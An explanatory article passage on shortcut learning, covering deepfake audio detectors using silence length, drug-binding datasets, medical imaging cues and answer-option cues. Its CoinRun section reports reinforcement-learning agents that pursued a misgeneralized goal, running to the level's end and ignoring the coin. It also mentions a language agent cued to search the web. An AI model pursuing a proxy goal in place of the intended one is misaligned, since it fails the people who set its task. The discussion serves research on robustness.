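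Models that received only the length of the silence at the start of each recording were up to 85% accurate. Their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected, was 15.1%. RawNet2, an established detector that analyses the whole recording, had an equal error rate of 3.6%. When the researchers trimmed the silences, this rose to 15.5%, no better than the models that received only the silence length.

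Trimming may also remove legitimate evidence, such as background noise that a speech generator fails to imitate, so the shortcut may not explain the whole increase. But the length of a silence is an unreliable cue for a detector, because anyone making a fake can change it in seconds.

### Predicting drug binding without the protein

A drug usually works by binding to a particular protein, and chemists use neural networks to predict which molecules will bind. The networks receive a three-dimensional model of the molecule and the protein together. Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance* that reliable measurements of such pairs are scarce, so researchers train and test on constructed data sets. One widely used set, DUD-E, lists known binding molecules for each protein and a larger number of decoys, which are molecules its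 makers chose because they probably don't bind.

*Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning*, a review of the field, describes two biases in DUD-E that make it possible to predict whether a molecule binds to a protein without using the protein, even though binding should depend on how the two fit together. The known binders often resemble one another, because chemists tend to develop new drugs by varying old ones, and the decoys are easy to tell from the binders. The review reports that networks trained on these data used only the molecule even when they also had the protein's structure.

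Researchers test for this by training one model on the molecule only and another on the protein only, then comparing both with the full model. In language inference, the same kind of test showed that a classifier could guess the label from the second sentence alone.

The wrong options in a multiple-choice exam are also negative examples, and they can reveal the answer. *MedQA-MM* (2026) checked six sets of medical image questions for cues in the wording, options and images. Its selection of 1,000 questions reduced models' accuracy to 12.33% when they saw only the options, and to 5.21% when they saw the text without the image. The paper describes the selection as having fewer shortcuts, not as free of them.

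On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 80.89% with the images and 67.56% without them, according to *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025). Some of the score without images may be legitimate, because a written case history alone can point to a diagnosis.

### Cues that come from medical practice

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays of these patients often show one. DeGrave describes studies in which detectors for collapsed lungs relied on the drain. Zech and colleagues had warned that such a detector could miss the condition in an emergency department, where patients have not yet had treatment. Testing the detector at another hospital might not reveal this problem, because doctors there insert drains too.

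A skin cancer system approved for sale in Europe had a similar problem. It relied partly on the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. Researchers discovered this by comparing the system's output before and after they marked patients' skin.

A model can also use one disease as a cue for another, because very ill patients often have several. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested current chest X-ray models for this shortcut. The study used an image generator to add one condition to a healthy patient's X-ray while keeping the rest of the anatomy the same. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic.

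Adding one condition changed every tested model's scores for the other conditions. The foundation model ElixrB reacted strongly to all the added conditions, and its scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another foundation model, relied least on such cues, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the conditions by 20 to 58 points.

Some of the higher scores for an enlarged heart could be correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart when the researchers had asked for something else. But that does not explain why fluid in the lungs would affect the score for a hernia.

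Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on real and edited X-rays together, which generally improved its accuracy, including on data from other hospitals. But each edited X-ray had only one added condition, and training on them introduced a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction, so the new model tended to underestimate one condition when another was present.

### The agent that ignored the coin

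Game designers can leave a misleading regularity in an environment even when they control it completely. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing whether agents can handle new levels. The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles, and gets its only reward for collecting a coin. The program can generate any number of levels, but the coin is always at the far right.

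*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on game levels where the coin was always at the end, so collecting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, although they could still get past the obstacles. The paper distinguishes this from a failure of ability, in which an agent dies or gets stuck.

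The share of coins collected understates the problem, because an agent can run into the coin while heading elsewhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time. An agent with standard training did only slightly better, possibly just because it was better at staying alive.

A small amount of variety fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, and the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were. The CoinRun study of 2023 instead let an agent keep learning, without rewards, on levels with moved coins. The agent learned to turn back for a coin it had passed.

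Such fixes are easier in a game than in a hospital. A designer can move the coin in every CoinRun level, but doctors can't withhold chest drains from patients to improve the training data. The language agent that learned to search the web when it saw a made-up index is more like the CoinRun case, because its trainers could have put the same cue before maths problems too.

### How common are these failures?

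These cases show that shortcuts occur in realistic data and can account for much of a model's apparent accuracy. We can't estimate from them how often this happens, because researchers are more likely to write about a model that fails in a surprising way than one that works as intended. DeGrave wrote in 2024 that the extent of the problem in medical imaging was unknown.

Published reports can also understate the problem. Several groups that built COVID-19 detectors checked them with the same kind of map that DeGrave and colleagues used, but showed results for only one to three X-rays and mentioned no shortcuts. Covering up the relevant part of an image doesn't always help detect shortcuts either. In *Mask of Truth*, this method gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-ray models, but accuracy showed no sign of one in glaucoma detection. The researchers warn that a model may look at the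 right place and still use the wrong feature.

Surveys that start from a list of models or data sets give a better idea of how often shortcuts occur, because they include the ones that pass. The evaluation of 20 pathology models found none that was fully robust. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used networks trained to detect differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative COVID-19 X-rays. It reports such differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other cues, such as markers or the patient's position.

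Both surveys covered research models or data, so neither gives a failure rate for the hundreds of medical AI systems that US regulators have approved.
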